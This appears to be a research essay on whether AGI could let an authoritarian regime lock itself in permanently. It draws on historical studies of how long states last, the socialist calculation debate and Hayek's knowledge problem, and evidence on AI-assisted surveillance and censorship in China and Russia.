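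Removing the threat of conquest can also give a state's internal problems time to develop. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* describes a computer model of agrarian states in the Old World. About 30 per cent of the modelled states collapse from within, as population growth leaves too few elite positions to go round, and growing neighbours annex the rest. Very large states have few rivals that could conquer them, but they do not last correspondingly longer, and all of the largest empires collapse from within. The model assumes that every agrarian state builds up the same internal pressure, so this result is weak evidence about a state run with AGI. It does show why a government without rivals would still have to solve its internal problems.

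Removing one threat to a regime can also reduce another. Defeat abroad may encourage generals to attempt a coup, so a regime with no foreign enemies might face fewer plots. Simply adding the risks of war and a coup then gives the wrong answer, because it treats them as separate dangers.

### Whether states become safer with age

If the hazard is constant, a regime's age doesn't help predict how much longer it will last. In the same way, an old radioactive atom is no more likely to decay in the next minute than a new one. Arbesman (2011), in *The Life-Spans of Empires*, studied about forty ancient empires and found that their rate of collapse did not depend on their age. The empires lasted about 220 years on average.

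Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, repeated the exercise with 168 empires from the past five thousand years. Their mean lifespan was 298 years and their median 210. The lifespans fit a constant hazard well. With that mean, about six of the 168 should have lasted more than a thousand years, and five did. Ciliberti notes that a good fit does not prove the hazard was constant. The results also depend on debatable choices about what counts as one empire, since the database counts each Chinese dynasty separately but Rome and Byzantium as one.

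Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues reached a different conclusion in a larger study, *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023). They analysed 324 states that existed between 2000 BC and AD 1800, using methods from medical research on how the risk of death changes with age. A state's risk of ending rose steeply over roughly its first two centuries and then levelled off. A second database, with 291 political units, showed a similar pattern, according to Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024). Scheffer and colleagues suggest that environmental damage, growing inequality, increasing complexity or institutions that enrich an elite might wear states down over time, but they have not established which of these is responsible.

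The difference may come partly from the data. Luke Kemp, who helped build the main database, explains in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (2024) that the "end" of a state can be anything from the collapse of a whole society to one ruling elite replacing another. So a Chinese dynasty that fell to a warlord counts as a state that ended, even though another emperor took over. This is a reasonable way to count when studying whether a regime lasts, but it exaggerates change when studying whether a country stays authoritarian.

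These studies disagree about young states, but none found that states generally become safer as they get older. Surviving for 300 years therefore doesn't show that a regime will last another 300. But the studies offer little direct evidence about modern governments. Scheffer's team left out the most recent states because many still exist and because, according to Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023), the dynamics of modern states are fundamentally different.

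Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner (2026), in *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires*, suggest why large states might weaken with age. They model an empire's territory *x* with the equation d*x*/d*t* = *rx*(1 − e^(α*t*)), where *r* is the rate of expansion, α is the rate at which the burden of administration grows, and time *t* runs from the empire's peak. The term in brackets is positive before the peak, so the empire expands, and negative afterwards, when the burden outweighs the gains and the empire shrinks. As an example of the growing burden, Britain's overseas Colonial Service grew from about 1,000 officers around 1900 to nearly 18,000 posts in 1954, roughly as fast as the model requires.

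The curve fits all fourteen empires that Roman and colleagues chose, but the test was not very demanding. They removed some abrupt losses from the data as probable quirks of record-keeping, including Portugal's loss of 90 per cent of its territory between 1820 and 1822. That loss was real, because Brazil became independent in 1822. Ciliberti found that empires typically collapse while they are still large, and that those lasting less than three centuries show no earlier decline. The curve also tracks territory, which can shrink for a long time without the government falling.

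### When a constant hazard misleads

The hazard may change as the ruler or the regime ages, or because the times change. *Power laws in the Roman Empire* (2020) finds that a curve with several turning points accurately describes how long Roman emperors reigned before dying violently. A constant hazard would have produced a simple exponential curve, like the one for China's emperors.

AGI could raise or lower the hazard. It might give a ruler better protection, but Finnveden and colleagues point out that it could also speed up the technological and social changes that cause wars and shifts of power. If ten years' worth of such events took place in one year, an annual hazard of 2.3 per cent would rise to about 21 per cent, and the regime's median life would fall from 30 years to three.

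An average can also hide large differences between regimes. Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way found that autocracies that began in revolution, such as communist regimes and Iran's, tend to last a very long time. *Political science meets physical science* summarises their explanation that revolutions unite the new elite, and that the new rulers destroy rival elites and leave society too fragmented to organise against them.

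Suppose half of all regimes have a 10 per cent chance of falling each year and the other half have a 0.1 per cent chance. The average is about 5 per cent, and a regime with a constant 5 per cent annual risk has practically no chance of lasting 1,000 years. Yet 18 per cent of the regimes in this mixed group would last that long, nearly all of them from the secure half. The history of ordinary dictatorships therefore cannot rule out lock-in, because one regime with an exceptionally low risk would be enough. For the same reason, a researcher might think a future AI-run regime has a 50 per cent chance of being extremely stable without expecting it to fall halfway through any particular period.

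### Lock-in by stages

A regime could start with a hazard above one in a million and lower it over time. Finnveden and colleagues argue that a dominant power could begin by investing enough in stability to expect to survive for a few decades. It could use those decades to build better safeguards, which might extend its expected life to a few hundred years, and then repeat the process. It would not have to make the whole investment or have all the necessary technology at the start, and it could learn from experience how to build more reliable AI systems. Its leaders could also wait to decide which values to preserve. There might never be a definite moment at which lock-in happened. The philosopher William MacAskill calls a section of Forethought's *Better Futures* "Lock-in escape velocity", a phrase that suits this process.

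The arithmetic supports the idea, provided that the hazard keeps falling fast enough. If the regime with a 2.3 per cent hazard halves that figure every 30 years, its chance of lasting forever is about 37 per cent. The chance is above zero because the hazards of all future years add up to a finite total. If the regime halves its hazard every ten years, the chance rises to about 71 per cent. But if the hazard stops falling at some level above zero, the regime will eventually end. At 0.01 per cent a year, it would have an even chance of lasting about another 7,000 years.

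Such a regime is most at risk early on. In the 30-year example, it has about a 40 per cent chance of falling in its first three decades, and if it survives them, its chance of lasting forever rises to about 60 per cent. Its opponents would therefore have their best opportunity then, when the regime might still look like an ordinary dictatorship.

Stalin, one of Svolik's established autocrats, went through something like the first stages of this process as he gradually weakened his allies, but he could not reduce his risk of dying of old age.

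Leaders might begin locking in a regime without intending to rule forever. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that if AGI greatly accelerated events, people in power might have to make society much more stable just to keep their positions and stay alive for a normal lifespan. That could mean enforcing international agreements centrally, or reorganising government so that it could continuously check its essential AI systems. Once leaders had set up such arrangements, making them last much longer might take little extra effort.

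Karnofsky adds that time may favour lock-in, because an open society can choose lock-in in any year but may never get the chance to reverse it. If an open world had a constant 0.1 per cent chance of becoming locked in each year, it would have a 63 per cent chance of doing so within 1,000 years. But the yearly chance could fall if an open society used each period of security to strengthen its defences against would-be autocrats. If the chance fell quickly enough, the society might remain open forever.

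## Can a central ruler know enough to run an economy?

A regime that tried to lock itself in by stages would need a working economy the whole time. Many totalitarian rulers have wanted to run their economies from the centre. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that nobody can do this well, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among millions of people and no single mind can gather it. This is the knowledge problem, and a planner would face it even if every factory manager and shopkeeper answered every question honestly.

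### The socialist calculation debate

The argument began in 1920, when the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises claimed that a socialist state could not calculate rationally. Suppose engineers can take a railway through a mountain or around it. The tunnel needs more cement and explosives, and the longer route needs more rails and fuel. In a market economy the engineers add up the prices and choose the cheaper route. If the state owns all the cement, rails and fuel, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no market prices. The engineers can't tell which route uses up less of what other people need.

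In the 1930s Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied that a planning board could set the missing prices itself. Lange's method was trial and error, as Fernández Salguero (2026) explains in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*. The board picks a price for cement and tells managers to treat it as given. The board lowers the price if cement piles up in warehouses and raises it if cement runs short. After enough corrections, prices should be close to those a market would have reached.

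In his 1945 essay "The Use of Knowledge in Society", Hayek argued that a central planning board would never have most of the facts it needed. Much useful knowledge concerns a particular place and moment. A haulier knows, for example, that one of his lorries will come back half empty on Thursday. Some knowledge is also tacit, meaning that people can use it but can't put it into words, as when a baker tells by touch that dough is ready. According to *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026), Hayek's essay also identifies a problem of reaction time. The lorry will have left by the time the facts reach the capital and an order comes back.

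Market prices let people act on such knowledge without passing it on. In Hayek's example, tin becomes scarcer and its price rises. Users don't need to know whether a mine has flooded or someone has found a new use for tin. The higher price gives each of them a reason to use less, and those who can most easily switch to something else will probably switch first. Hayek concluded that the people on the spot should make the decisions, and that prices should coordinate those decisions.

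Lange returned to the subject in the 1960s, when he could point to electronic computers. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* quotes his description of the market as "a computing device of the pre-electronic age", which planners could replace by solving their equations on a machine. Victor Glushkov had already proposed a nationwide computer network to the Soviet authorities in 1962, and the CIA was worried enough to create a taskforce. Computers help with the complaint that planners calculate too slowly, but planners still need a way to get the numbers that go into the equations.

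### Soviet planning

Soviet planners did much of their work by hand. For each important product they drew up a balance that compared expected supplies with the needs of industry, households and foreign customers. Changing one balance upset others. Suppose each tonne of steel takes half a tonne of coal to make, each tonne of coal takes a tenth of a tonne of steel in mining equipment, and the country wants 100 tonnes of each for final use. Making those 100 tonnes of steel takes another 50 tonnes of coal, and mining the original 100 tonnes of coal takes another 10 tonnes of steel. The extra coal requires 5 more tonnes of steel, the extra steel requires 5 more tonnes of coal, and so on. The totals come to about 116 tonnes of steel and 158 tonnes of coal.

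The economist Wassily Leontief wrote the general problem as *x* = *Ax* + *d*. Here *d* lists the final demands, *A* gives the amount of each product needed to make one unit of every other product, and *x* lists the total outputs required. A person can solve this on paper for two products. In 1983 the Soviet Union had close to 50,000 industrial establishments and about 12 million products, counting each type of ball bearing and each size of brown shoe separately. *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012), by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, takes these figures from the economist Alec Nove.

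Nobody could follow every change through 12 million balances by hand, so planners lumped products together and worked with totals. The data also needed a lot of preparation. *Optimizing things in the USSR* (Said, 2016) mentions a researcher who complained that he spent 90 per cent of his time cleaning data and only 10 per cent modelling.

When planners lumped products together, they lost information that mattered to the people who used them. A factory can meet a target set in tonnes by making goods that are too heavy. Nikita Khrushchev complained in 1959 that Soviet factories made chandeliers as heavy as possible because the plan counted them by weight. A target in square metres encourages factories to make sheet steel too thin. The country could therefore run short of one type of product while another type piled up unsold.

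Central planning had some successes. The Soviet Union built heavy industry quickly, supplied the army that drove back Germany, and put the first person into orbit in 1961. Planners did best when leaders badly wanted a few things, such as tanks and rockets, and could check whether they had them. They did worst with clothes and restaurants, where success depended on the wishes of millions of people. A dictator who cares more about tanks than clothes has an easier problem than the one Hayek described, because he is not trying to satisfy everybody.

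### The cost of computing a plan

Planners have to balance supplies and needs, but choosing what to make and which method to use is harder. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich showed how to make these choices with linear programming, a technique for getting the most out of limited resources. In the notation of Shalizi's follow-up, *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* (2012), the planner looks for the list of outputs *y* that makes *v* · *y* as large as possible while keeping *Cy* ≤ *x*. The list *v* gives the value of a unit of each output, *C* gives the amount of each resource that unit uses, and *x* lists the resources available.

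The solution also produces a "shadow price" for each resource, the extra value the economy could create with one more unit of it. Kantorovich's method can therefore supply the prices that Mises thought a socialist state would lack, but only if somebody already knows *v*, *C* and *x*.

Shalizi estimated how long it would take to compute a plan for the whole Soviet economy. With the best general methods of the time, the number of steps grew roughly as *n*^3.5, where *n* is the number of variables, so a problem with a thousand times as many variables took about 30 billion times as long. Commercial software could solve a problem with 12 million variables in a few minutes, and he generously assumed one second. But a coat in Smolensk is no use to somebody in Moscow, so the plan has to treat the same product in different places as different variables. Only 1,000 locations would bring the total to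 12 billion variables, and a single plan would take about a thousand years to compute. Accepting a slightly worse plan would save very little time.

That figure is now probably much too high. *PDLP* (Applegate, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) describes a solver that needs far less memory than the older methods because it works by repeatedly multiplying the table *C* by lists of numbers. The team tested it on eleven problems whose tables had between 125 million and 6.3 billion nonzero entries. (One entry might record the amount of cotton in one type of towel.) The solver came within 1 per cent of the best answer on eight of the eleven, in at most six days on one machine. An established method of the kind in Shalizi's estimate ran out of memory on eight of the eleven. *D-PDLP* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has since spread this type of calculation across several graphics processors.

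If each of Shalizi's 12 billion variables had ten inputs, the table would have 120 billion entries, about 19 times as many as the largest test problem. Solving time depends on a problem's structure as well as its size, so nobody can simply scale up from the tests. Shalizi saw the obstacle as one of scale, and expected planning to become feasible for larger and larger problems as computers improved.

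Faster computers would not remove every mathematical difficulty. Linear programming assumes that the thousandth unit costs the same as the first, but an aeroplane from Moscow to Novosibirsk costs nearly as much to fly empty as full. With costs like these, no general method can find the best plan in a reasonable time. Markets don't reliably find it either, and often produce monopolies instead. A ruler content with a plan about as good as a market's results might manage with an approximate solution.

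Somebody also has to set *v*, which means deciding, for example, how many towels are worth one lab coat. A dictator who spent one second on each of 12 million products, working eight hours a day, would need more than a year to value them all once. Shalizi concludes that the dictator would have to delegate nearly all of these choices to officials, who would have no way of knowing what he wanted. An aligned AI might do better by learning his preferences and extending them to cases he had never considered.

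AI is unlikely to solve this part of the problem, according to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. Optimisation offers no objective way to weigh aims that have no common measure, such as war production and civilian comfort. A language model can propose a balance, but there is no general way to measure how good it is. This would be a bigger problem for a democracy than for a dictatorship, since a dictator only has to satisfy himself.

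Simulations have not settled whether planning would work. Fernández Salguero compared a planner with a market of 140 firms in simulated economies of 150 sectors. The average welfare loss, a score combining eleven measures such as unmet demand and inequality, was 0.10 under the planner and 0.31 under the market. But he warns that the design favoured the planner, who knew how much of every input each product required. The planner therefore started with much of the knowledge that Hayek said planners could never collect. The firms made no use of this information, and in one representative economy 41 per cent of the sectors had no firm.

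### Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, ask what happens if AI can bring that knowledge to the centre. They model a firm with a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run a café. The three parties first agree who will own the cafés. Each then invests effort, for example in learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat, and finally they divide the income. Their contracts are incomplete because nobody can specify in advance every possible situation or how hard each person should work. People therefore invest only as much as they expect to gain.

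Each party's share of the income depends on what it could produce without the others. The model divides income by the Shapley value, so each party receives the average of what it adds on joining the business, taken over every order in which the three could join. In a third of the orders, a manager joins last and completes the business. In a sixth, she joins headquarters alone. In the other half, she joins before headquarters and has to work by herself, because the managers cannot cooperate without headquarters. Owning her café therefore helps her, because she can still run it if negotiations with headquarters fail.

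The coordination gain, λ, is the factor by which an investment becomes more productive when headquarters directs both cafés together instead of one. Local autonomy, α, lies between 0 and 1. It compares how productive a manager's investment is when she runs her café alone with its productivity *V* when she and headquarters run that one café together. Her incentive to invest includes a term from the business as a whole, which is the same under both arrangements, plus one of these amounts:

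- λ*V*/6 if headquarters owns the cafés;
- *V*/6 + α*V*/2 if the managers own them.

The first amount is larger when λ > 1 + 3α. Headquarters always has a stronger incentive to invest when it owns the cafés, so central ownership is better overall whenever this condition holds. If α is 0.2, λ has to exceed 1.6, so coordination must make investment more than 60 per cent more productive. If managers do just as well alone, so that α is 1, λ has to exceed 4. Central ownership can be better even below these thresholds if headquarters' effort matters much more than the managers'.

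So far, the model has assumed that headquarters can run any café it owns. To represent Hayek's argument, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig add local knowledge that only a café's manager can hold and without which the café produces nothing. If headquarters owns both cafés but only one manager works with it, the other café produces nothing. There is then nothing to coordinate, so λ no longer affects the comparison. Central ownership now weakens the managers' incentives without strengthening those of headquarters, so local ownership is better however large λ is.

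AI can reverse this result by turning local knowledge into data that headquarters can copy. It can read old paper records, learn from recordings of skilled workers, and find patterns people had missed. Shopkeepers used to know better than distant executives which stock was spare and which customers liked peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's head office can now work out much of this from its checkout data. Once the knowledge can move to headquarters along with the café, the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again.

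AI can also increase the number of businesses that headquarters can keep track of. If there are *N* cafés and headquarters can process information about only *K* of them, central ownership is better when

λ > (*N*/*K*) × [1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)].

With an α of 0.2 and 100 cafés, of which headquarters can follow ten, λ would have to exceed 12. If headquarters could follow all 100, λ would only have to exceed 1.2. *K* is already rising because some AI models can read up to a couple of thousand pages at once and look up facts in very large databases.

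Brynjolfsson and Hitzig draw their evidence mostly from older information technology. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields used a central computer system to instruct each of its cookie shops when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. From 1987, Walmart linked every store to head office by satellite, and central rather than local managers decided what each store would stock. The four largest firms' share of American retail rose from less than 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent.

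The cookie shops and Walmart show that taking decisions away from local managers can be profitable. Market-share figures are weaker evidence, because firms also grow through mergers, and a large firm may let its branches make many decisions. There was still little direct evidence about AI when Brynjolfsson and Hitzig wrote. A language model that Anthropic put in charge of a small online shop in 2025 made some very bad choices and failed to make a profit.

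Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect some decisions to stay local. People are still better at some manual work, at reading faces, and at handling rare situations with little data. A drone in combat may have to react within milliseconds, and a rover on Mars cannot wait for instructions from Earth. Local decisions may also work better in turbulent times. Competition law, privacy law and professional licensing can prevent centralisation even where it would be efficient, and people may simply want a human judge or doctor. They think the technical limits will apply to a shrinking share of the economy. Legal limits would give little protection against a dictator, who could repeal the privacy laws and take the data.

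### From a firm to a state

Walmart plans on an enormous scale, but inside a market. It can look up the price of a lorry, compare its profits with its competitors', and see when customers go elsewhere. A state that owned everything would have no competitors to compare itself with or lose customers to. Shalizi argues that planning works inside firms partly because profit gives them a clear, narrow goal, which a whole economy lacks.

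The parties in Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model also choose their arrangement together, for their joint benefit, and a manager who gives up her café still receives a share of what her effort adds. A dictator could take both the café and the share, which would leave the manager little reason to work hard. Aligned AI workers would avoid this problem because they would work hard without a share of the income.

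The gain from coordination also varies widely. A steelworks may gain a lot from coordinating with its coal mine, but it gains almost nothing from coordinating with a hairdresser in another city. The model supports the prediction that AI will make efficient organisations larger, but it doesn't imply that the most efficient size is an entire country, let alone the world.

A ruler might not need to plan the whole economy. One reader, in a comment the Cosmos Institute published below its essay, accepts that AI will not produce a completely planned economy but argues that it could still make society far more centralised. The reader compares the present economy to an ant colony and thinks AI could make it much more like a single body. A state that planned energy, transport, food and weapons, but not less vital services such as hairdressing, would control most of what matters to its survival.

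### Knowledge that does not exist yet

Some of what a planner would like to know isn't recorded anywhere because people haven't decided it yet. Before touchscreen phones went on sale, even the people who later bought them didn't know how much they would pay. According to the Cosmos Institute's essay, a planner has no fixed economy to measure, because people change their expectations when they see the planner measuring and intervening. The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* (2025) reports a related argument by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Drawing on a 1964 essay by Hayek, he doubts that AI could accurately predict complex systems whose parts influence one another.

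Neither markets nor a central ruler can predict which new products people will want. Firms try out products and drop the ones that fail, and a ruler could also test a product in a few cities and see whether people bought it. But independent people would lose the chance to bet their own money on ideas the ruler considers foolish. This loss would matter less if AGI did most of the inventing, because many new ideas would then first appear in the ruler's own data centres. People's tastes would remain as scattered as before, so the objection that a ruler cannot know enough still has considerable force for an economy meant to please its consumers.

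AI could also make the economy harder to plan. Robson and Tosi, in *AI and Political Economy*, point out that AI systems will buy, sell and make decisions too. A planning AI would have to model all the others, including their models of one another. Robson and Tosi think this is impossible unless nearly all citizens let their AI systems share information widely. In a dictatorship, however, citizens might have no choice. A ruler who controlled the supply of advanced chips could make every AI system share its information with his own, or allow only copies of a single model.

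Without that control, AI might strengthen local businesses as much as the centre. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that if local managers can copy headquarters' knowledge, decentralisation may become workable where it was not before. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay adds that the economy is likely to be less centralised if small, cheap models can do much of the work of large ones.

The economist Daron Acemoglu replies in Project Syndicate that even a ruler who knew everything might not use his knowledge for anyone else's good. Five million Ukrainians died of famine in the early 1930s, and Acemoglu denies that they died because Stalin failed to compute the right allocation of grain. Stalin had enough information, and he used it to take as much grain from Ukraine as he could. This is a good reason not to trust a central authority with such power, but it is no reason to expect the authority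 to fall, since Stalin ruled for another twenty years after the famine.

Acemoglu also doubts that markets will keep knowledge dispersed, because a large share of humanity could end up getting its information from the same AI model. A government that seized the company behind that model would gain a great deal of information without having to collect it.

### Whether inefficiency would end a regime

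Even if Hayek is right, and a centrally planned economy with AGI would always be much poorer than a market economy with AGI, a regime that relied on central planning could still survive. The Soviet Union kept central planning for about sixty years. More than 30 million people starved to death in China around 1960, partly because officials had exaggerated the harvests, but Mao's party stayed in power. The Kim family kept power in North Korea through the famine of the 1990s. Ancient empires often lasted two or three centuries with very little economic growth.

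Waste endangers a ruler when it leaves him unable to pay his soldiers and allies or keep essential services running. AGI could make that much less likely. If it raised a country's output tenfold and bad planning then wasted half, the regime would still have five times as much as before. But even a rich regime could be in serious trouble if it mismanaged the power stations that its computers and surveillance depended on.

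A world dictatorship would also have no richer states to fall behind. There is little historical evidence of how long a planned economy could last without richer rivals, because every modern one has had them.

A ruler can also avoid much of the knowledge problem by leaving most of the economy to markets. The Chinese Communist Party has done this since Deng's reforms and has kept its hold on power. Hayek's argument therefore applies much less to an autocrat who steps in only where he cares about the result than to a totalitarian ruler who directs everything. But markets make some people rich without the ruler's help. Those people could become dangerous to him, and they would have good reason to hide any plot.

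## Can a ruler learn what subjects and officials hide?

A ruler has to deal with concealment as well as dispersed knowledge. If people fear him, his subjects hide what they think of him and his officials hide what has gone wrong. Dictators have always depended on other people to find out the truth, and those people had their own reasons to distort it. AI might let a ruler bypass them by reading his subjects' messages and checking his officials' figures for him.

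### The dictator's dilemma

The economist Ronald Wintrobe described the basic problem, which he called the dictator's dilemma, in *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998). The more power a dictator has to hurt people, the more reason they have to appear loyal, and the less he can learn from their apparent loyalty. This applies to generals and party bosses as well as to the public, so a dictator can't rely on his allies to tell him who is plotting against him. He therefore buys loyalty with jobs, contracts and privileges as well as using fear, and he tends to overpay because he can't tell who would have stayed loyal for less.

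Another economist, Timur Kuran, looked at the same problem from the subjects' side. He coined the term "preference falsification" for publicly expressing loyalty or approval that one does not privately feel. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he used the concept to explain why revolutions surprise almost everyone.

In a simplified version of his argument, a factory has 100 workers who all privately hate the government. The first will protest alone. The second will join only if two others are already protesting. The third also needs two, the fourth needs three, and so on up to the last, who needs ninety-nine. The first worker protests, nobody joins him, and the police take him away. But if a rise in food prices makes the second worker angry enough to join a single protester, the third has the two he needs, the fourth has three, and soon all 100 are protesting. An opinion survey the day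 before would have produced almost the same results in both cases.

The workers can't foresee this either, because they don't know how many others each colleague is waiting for. In a survey that Kuran cites, taken a few months after the Berlin Wall fell, 76 per cent of East Germans said that the revolution had taken them completely by surprise, and only 5 per cent had expected it. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, could not prevent the revolution even with about 90,000 staff and at least 170,000 informers, together roughly one for every 60 people.

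Watching people more closely can make them hide more. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025), which models how people choose between speaking out and keeping quiet, predicts more self-censorship as surveillance improves, other things being equal. It also cites a study which found that Twitter users in Hong Kong deleted old posts and avoided politics after a new national security law.

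Silence protects a ruler in one way, since people who think they are alone in opposing him rarely rebel. He would like to know what his subjects think without letting them learn what others think. Some authoritarian governments try to do this with petition systems and with opinion polls whose results only officials may see.

### Grain reports in the Great Leap Forward

Officials can do even more damage than subjects by hiding the truth. In 1958 Mao launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise China rapidly and merge its farms into giant communes. Local officials competed to report record harvests. Anyone who reported an ordinary harvest risked his career or worse, since the party had just branded about half a million people "rightists". Each level of government added up the figures from the level below and often raised them.

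| Year | Harvest announced at the time | Later official figure | Grain the state took |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 375 million tonnes | 200 million | 59 million |
| 1959 | 270 million tonnes | 170 million | 67 million |
| 1960 | none | 144 million | 51 million |

The Chinese government published the later figures after Mao's death. The last column shows how much grain the state collected before it sold some back to villages.

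The Chinese state based its demands for grain on the harvests it thought it had. In 1959 it took about 40 per cent of a crop that had shrunk by 15 per cent. Leaders believed China had more grain than it could eat, so farmers planted about 9 per cent less land with grain that year, and the country exported some four million tonnes. The famine that followed killed more than 30 million people.

Mao had some idea that officials were exaggerating harvests. In April 1959 he wrote to local officials urging them to report what they could really grow. In July his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, sent him a letter criticising the exaggeration, and Mao dismissed him and began a campaign against officials who shared Peng's doubts. After that, it was risky for an official to report a bad harvest. Mao lacked accurate figures largely because he punished people who offered them, and a reliable source would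 have helped only if he had been willing to use it.

### Surveillance and protest

The most careful evidence that AI helps an authoritarian regime comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues matched nearly three million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019 with news reports of 9,267 protests, public demands and threats. In about 28,000 of the contracts, police forces and other security agencies bought from facial-recognition firms. The study compares prefectures, the units of local government below the province, quarter by quarter.

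Unrest led Chinese security agencies to buy more facial-recognition AI. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it typically varies), they bought about 0.2 standard deviations more in the following quarter. A third factor could have caused both, such as rapid economic change in the same cities, so Beraja and colleagues also estimated the effect using only the unrest they could predict from local weather and from unrest elsewhere in China on the same day. A thunderstorm can affect whether people gather in the street, but it should not otherwise change how much software the police want. The effect by this estimate was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

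They then tested whether the purchases reduced unrest. Weather that usually led to more unrest had a smaller effect in prefectures whose security agencies had already acquired more AI. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no such difference, so general wealth or technical skill probably does not explain the result. The regime's suppliers also benefited. Two years after a firm won its first security contract in a place with recent unrest, it was producing about 49 per cent more software, and such contracts tripled the likelihood that a firm would start exporting.

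The agencies bought more surveillance cameras at the same time, and those with more AI moved police recruitment towards skilled desk jobs, so the drop in unrest may have come from all three changes together. The counts of unrest also come from the news media, so they would exaggerate the drop if better surveillance helped officials keep protests out of the news. Beraja and colleagues think this unlikely, because Chinese censors have generally tolerated reports of local unrest. They don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability, and a local protest is much less serious than a threat to the regime.

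Facial recognition can help the police act before a protest without knowing anybody's opinions. *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism* (Bernard, 2026) reports on a study of Sfera, a facial-recognition system in the Moscow metro. Police used it to find people who had taken part in earlier protests and arrest them before new protests that were planned. This is much easier than finding unknown opponents, because the police already have a list of faces.

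*Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Erica Frantz, Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Joseph Wright, 2020) covers censorship and internet shutdowns as well as surveillance. In *Foreign Affairs*, the same three researchers reported that 37 of 91 dictatorships collapsed between 2000 and 2017, and that the survivors had used more digital repression on average. According to Democracy Digest's summary of their work, the typical dictatorship lasted about ten years between 1946 and 2000 and has lasted nearly 25 since. One reason they give, in an extract published by the American think tank CNAS (2020), is lower cost, since software can read people's messages without the large network of informers the Stasi needed.

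These comparisons can't establish that the technology kept the regimes in power. A rich, well-organised regime can afford better surveillance and would probably last longer anyway. The decline of short-lived military juntas would also have made the typical dictatorship last longer. And the figures stop in 2017, when few governments had much AI.

China also provides some contrary evidence. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, point out that the China Dissent Monitor has recorded more and more public dissent even as digital control has tightened. Cameras do nothing about unpaid wages, seized land or polluted water, and people who know that the state is watching them may trust it less. But the increase is compatible with Beraja's results because, as Carrozza and colleagues acknowledge, there might have been even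 more protests without the cameras.

### What censorship software doesn't see

In 2018 the historian Yuval Noah Harari suggested that concentrating information, which handicapped twentieth-century dictatorships, could become a decisive advantage for dictatorships that use AI. Farrell (2023) replies in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* that AI systems will rely on bad data.

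His main evidence is an experiment by the political scientist Eddie Yang. Software learns to censor from examples of what people have written and what censors have removed. If people are too frightened to write anything forbidden, it has little to learn from. Yang calls this the authoritarian data problem in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*. He took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter, and scored their political sensitivity with a model from a Chinese social media company. The AI became less accurate at censorship as repression increased, and the drop was largest during political crises, when people suddenly said what they had been keeping to themselves. According to Farrell, adding more posts from the same censored source barely helped, but adding posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter, who could write more freely, did help.

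So censors in Beijing benefit from free speech abroad, and a world dictatorship would lose that benefit. It could keep archives from freer times, but they would become less useful as slang and grievances changed. A reader commenting on Farrell's post compared this to an old joke in which the Soviets conquer the world but leave Finland capitalist to find out what things should cost.

Foreign posts are an imperfect substitute even now, because people under censorship develop their own ways of speaking. In a survey of 523 Chinese social media users described in *How We Express Ourselves Freely* (2022), 90.4 per cent said they censored themselves at least a little. Some people use puns and words that sound alike. In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (2026), Law, a former Hong Kong legislator, advises Chinese dissidents on foreign platforms to write as plainly as possible so that censors can't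 collect examples of this coded language. Law adds that Chinese platforms still need human reviewers for ambiguous posts.

But censors can move fast once they know what to look for. In September 2025 a microphone picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. Law describes a man who then joked about immortality to a colleague on WeChat, China's main messaging app. The message disappeared from his phone and never reached the colleague.

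Yang's experiment measures how well software recognises forbidden posts, not how much a ruler knows about public opinion or whether his ignorance causes him to lose power. A regime in a crisis can also shut off the internet without understanding anyone's posts. Another of Farrell's readers objected that the Chinese Communist Party survived 1960 and 1989 with reports from local officials and informers, and may not need very good data now.

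Newer AI may also need fewer examples. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) warned that language models can learn to spot a particular kind of text, such as political dissent, from only a few samples. They have already been trained on a lot of other text, so they don't have to learn what criticism looks like from frightened people's posts. But in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, the political scientist Molly Roberts told Rory Truex that a model censored by a regime may be worse at recognising politics. In the same interview, her colleague Jennifer Pan described asking the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek about tickets for the Great Wall. The conversation touched on Mao, and the whole exchange disappeared, including the opening times.

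### The calibration dilemma

Pan lost her chat because somebody had set a filter to catch too much. Any system that scores people or messages for suspicion needs a threshold, and Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that any threshold an autocrat picks exposes him to some danger. If he sets it low, he catches more opponents but also harasses more innocent people, who may turn against him. Raising it spares more of those people but misses more opponents. They call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma.

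Finding hidden opponents seems especially hard for a ruler because they are rare. Suppose ten people in a million are opponents, and a test correctly classifies 99 per cent of opponents and 99 per cent of everyone else. On average it flags 9.9 of the ten opponents. It also flags 1 per cent of the other 999,990 people, or about 10,000, so only about one flagged person in a thousand is an opponent. Anastasopoulos and Lian conclude that "no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic of rare events".

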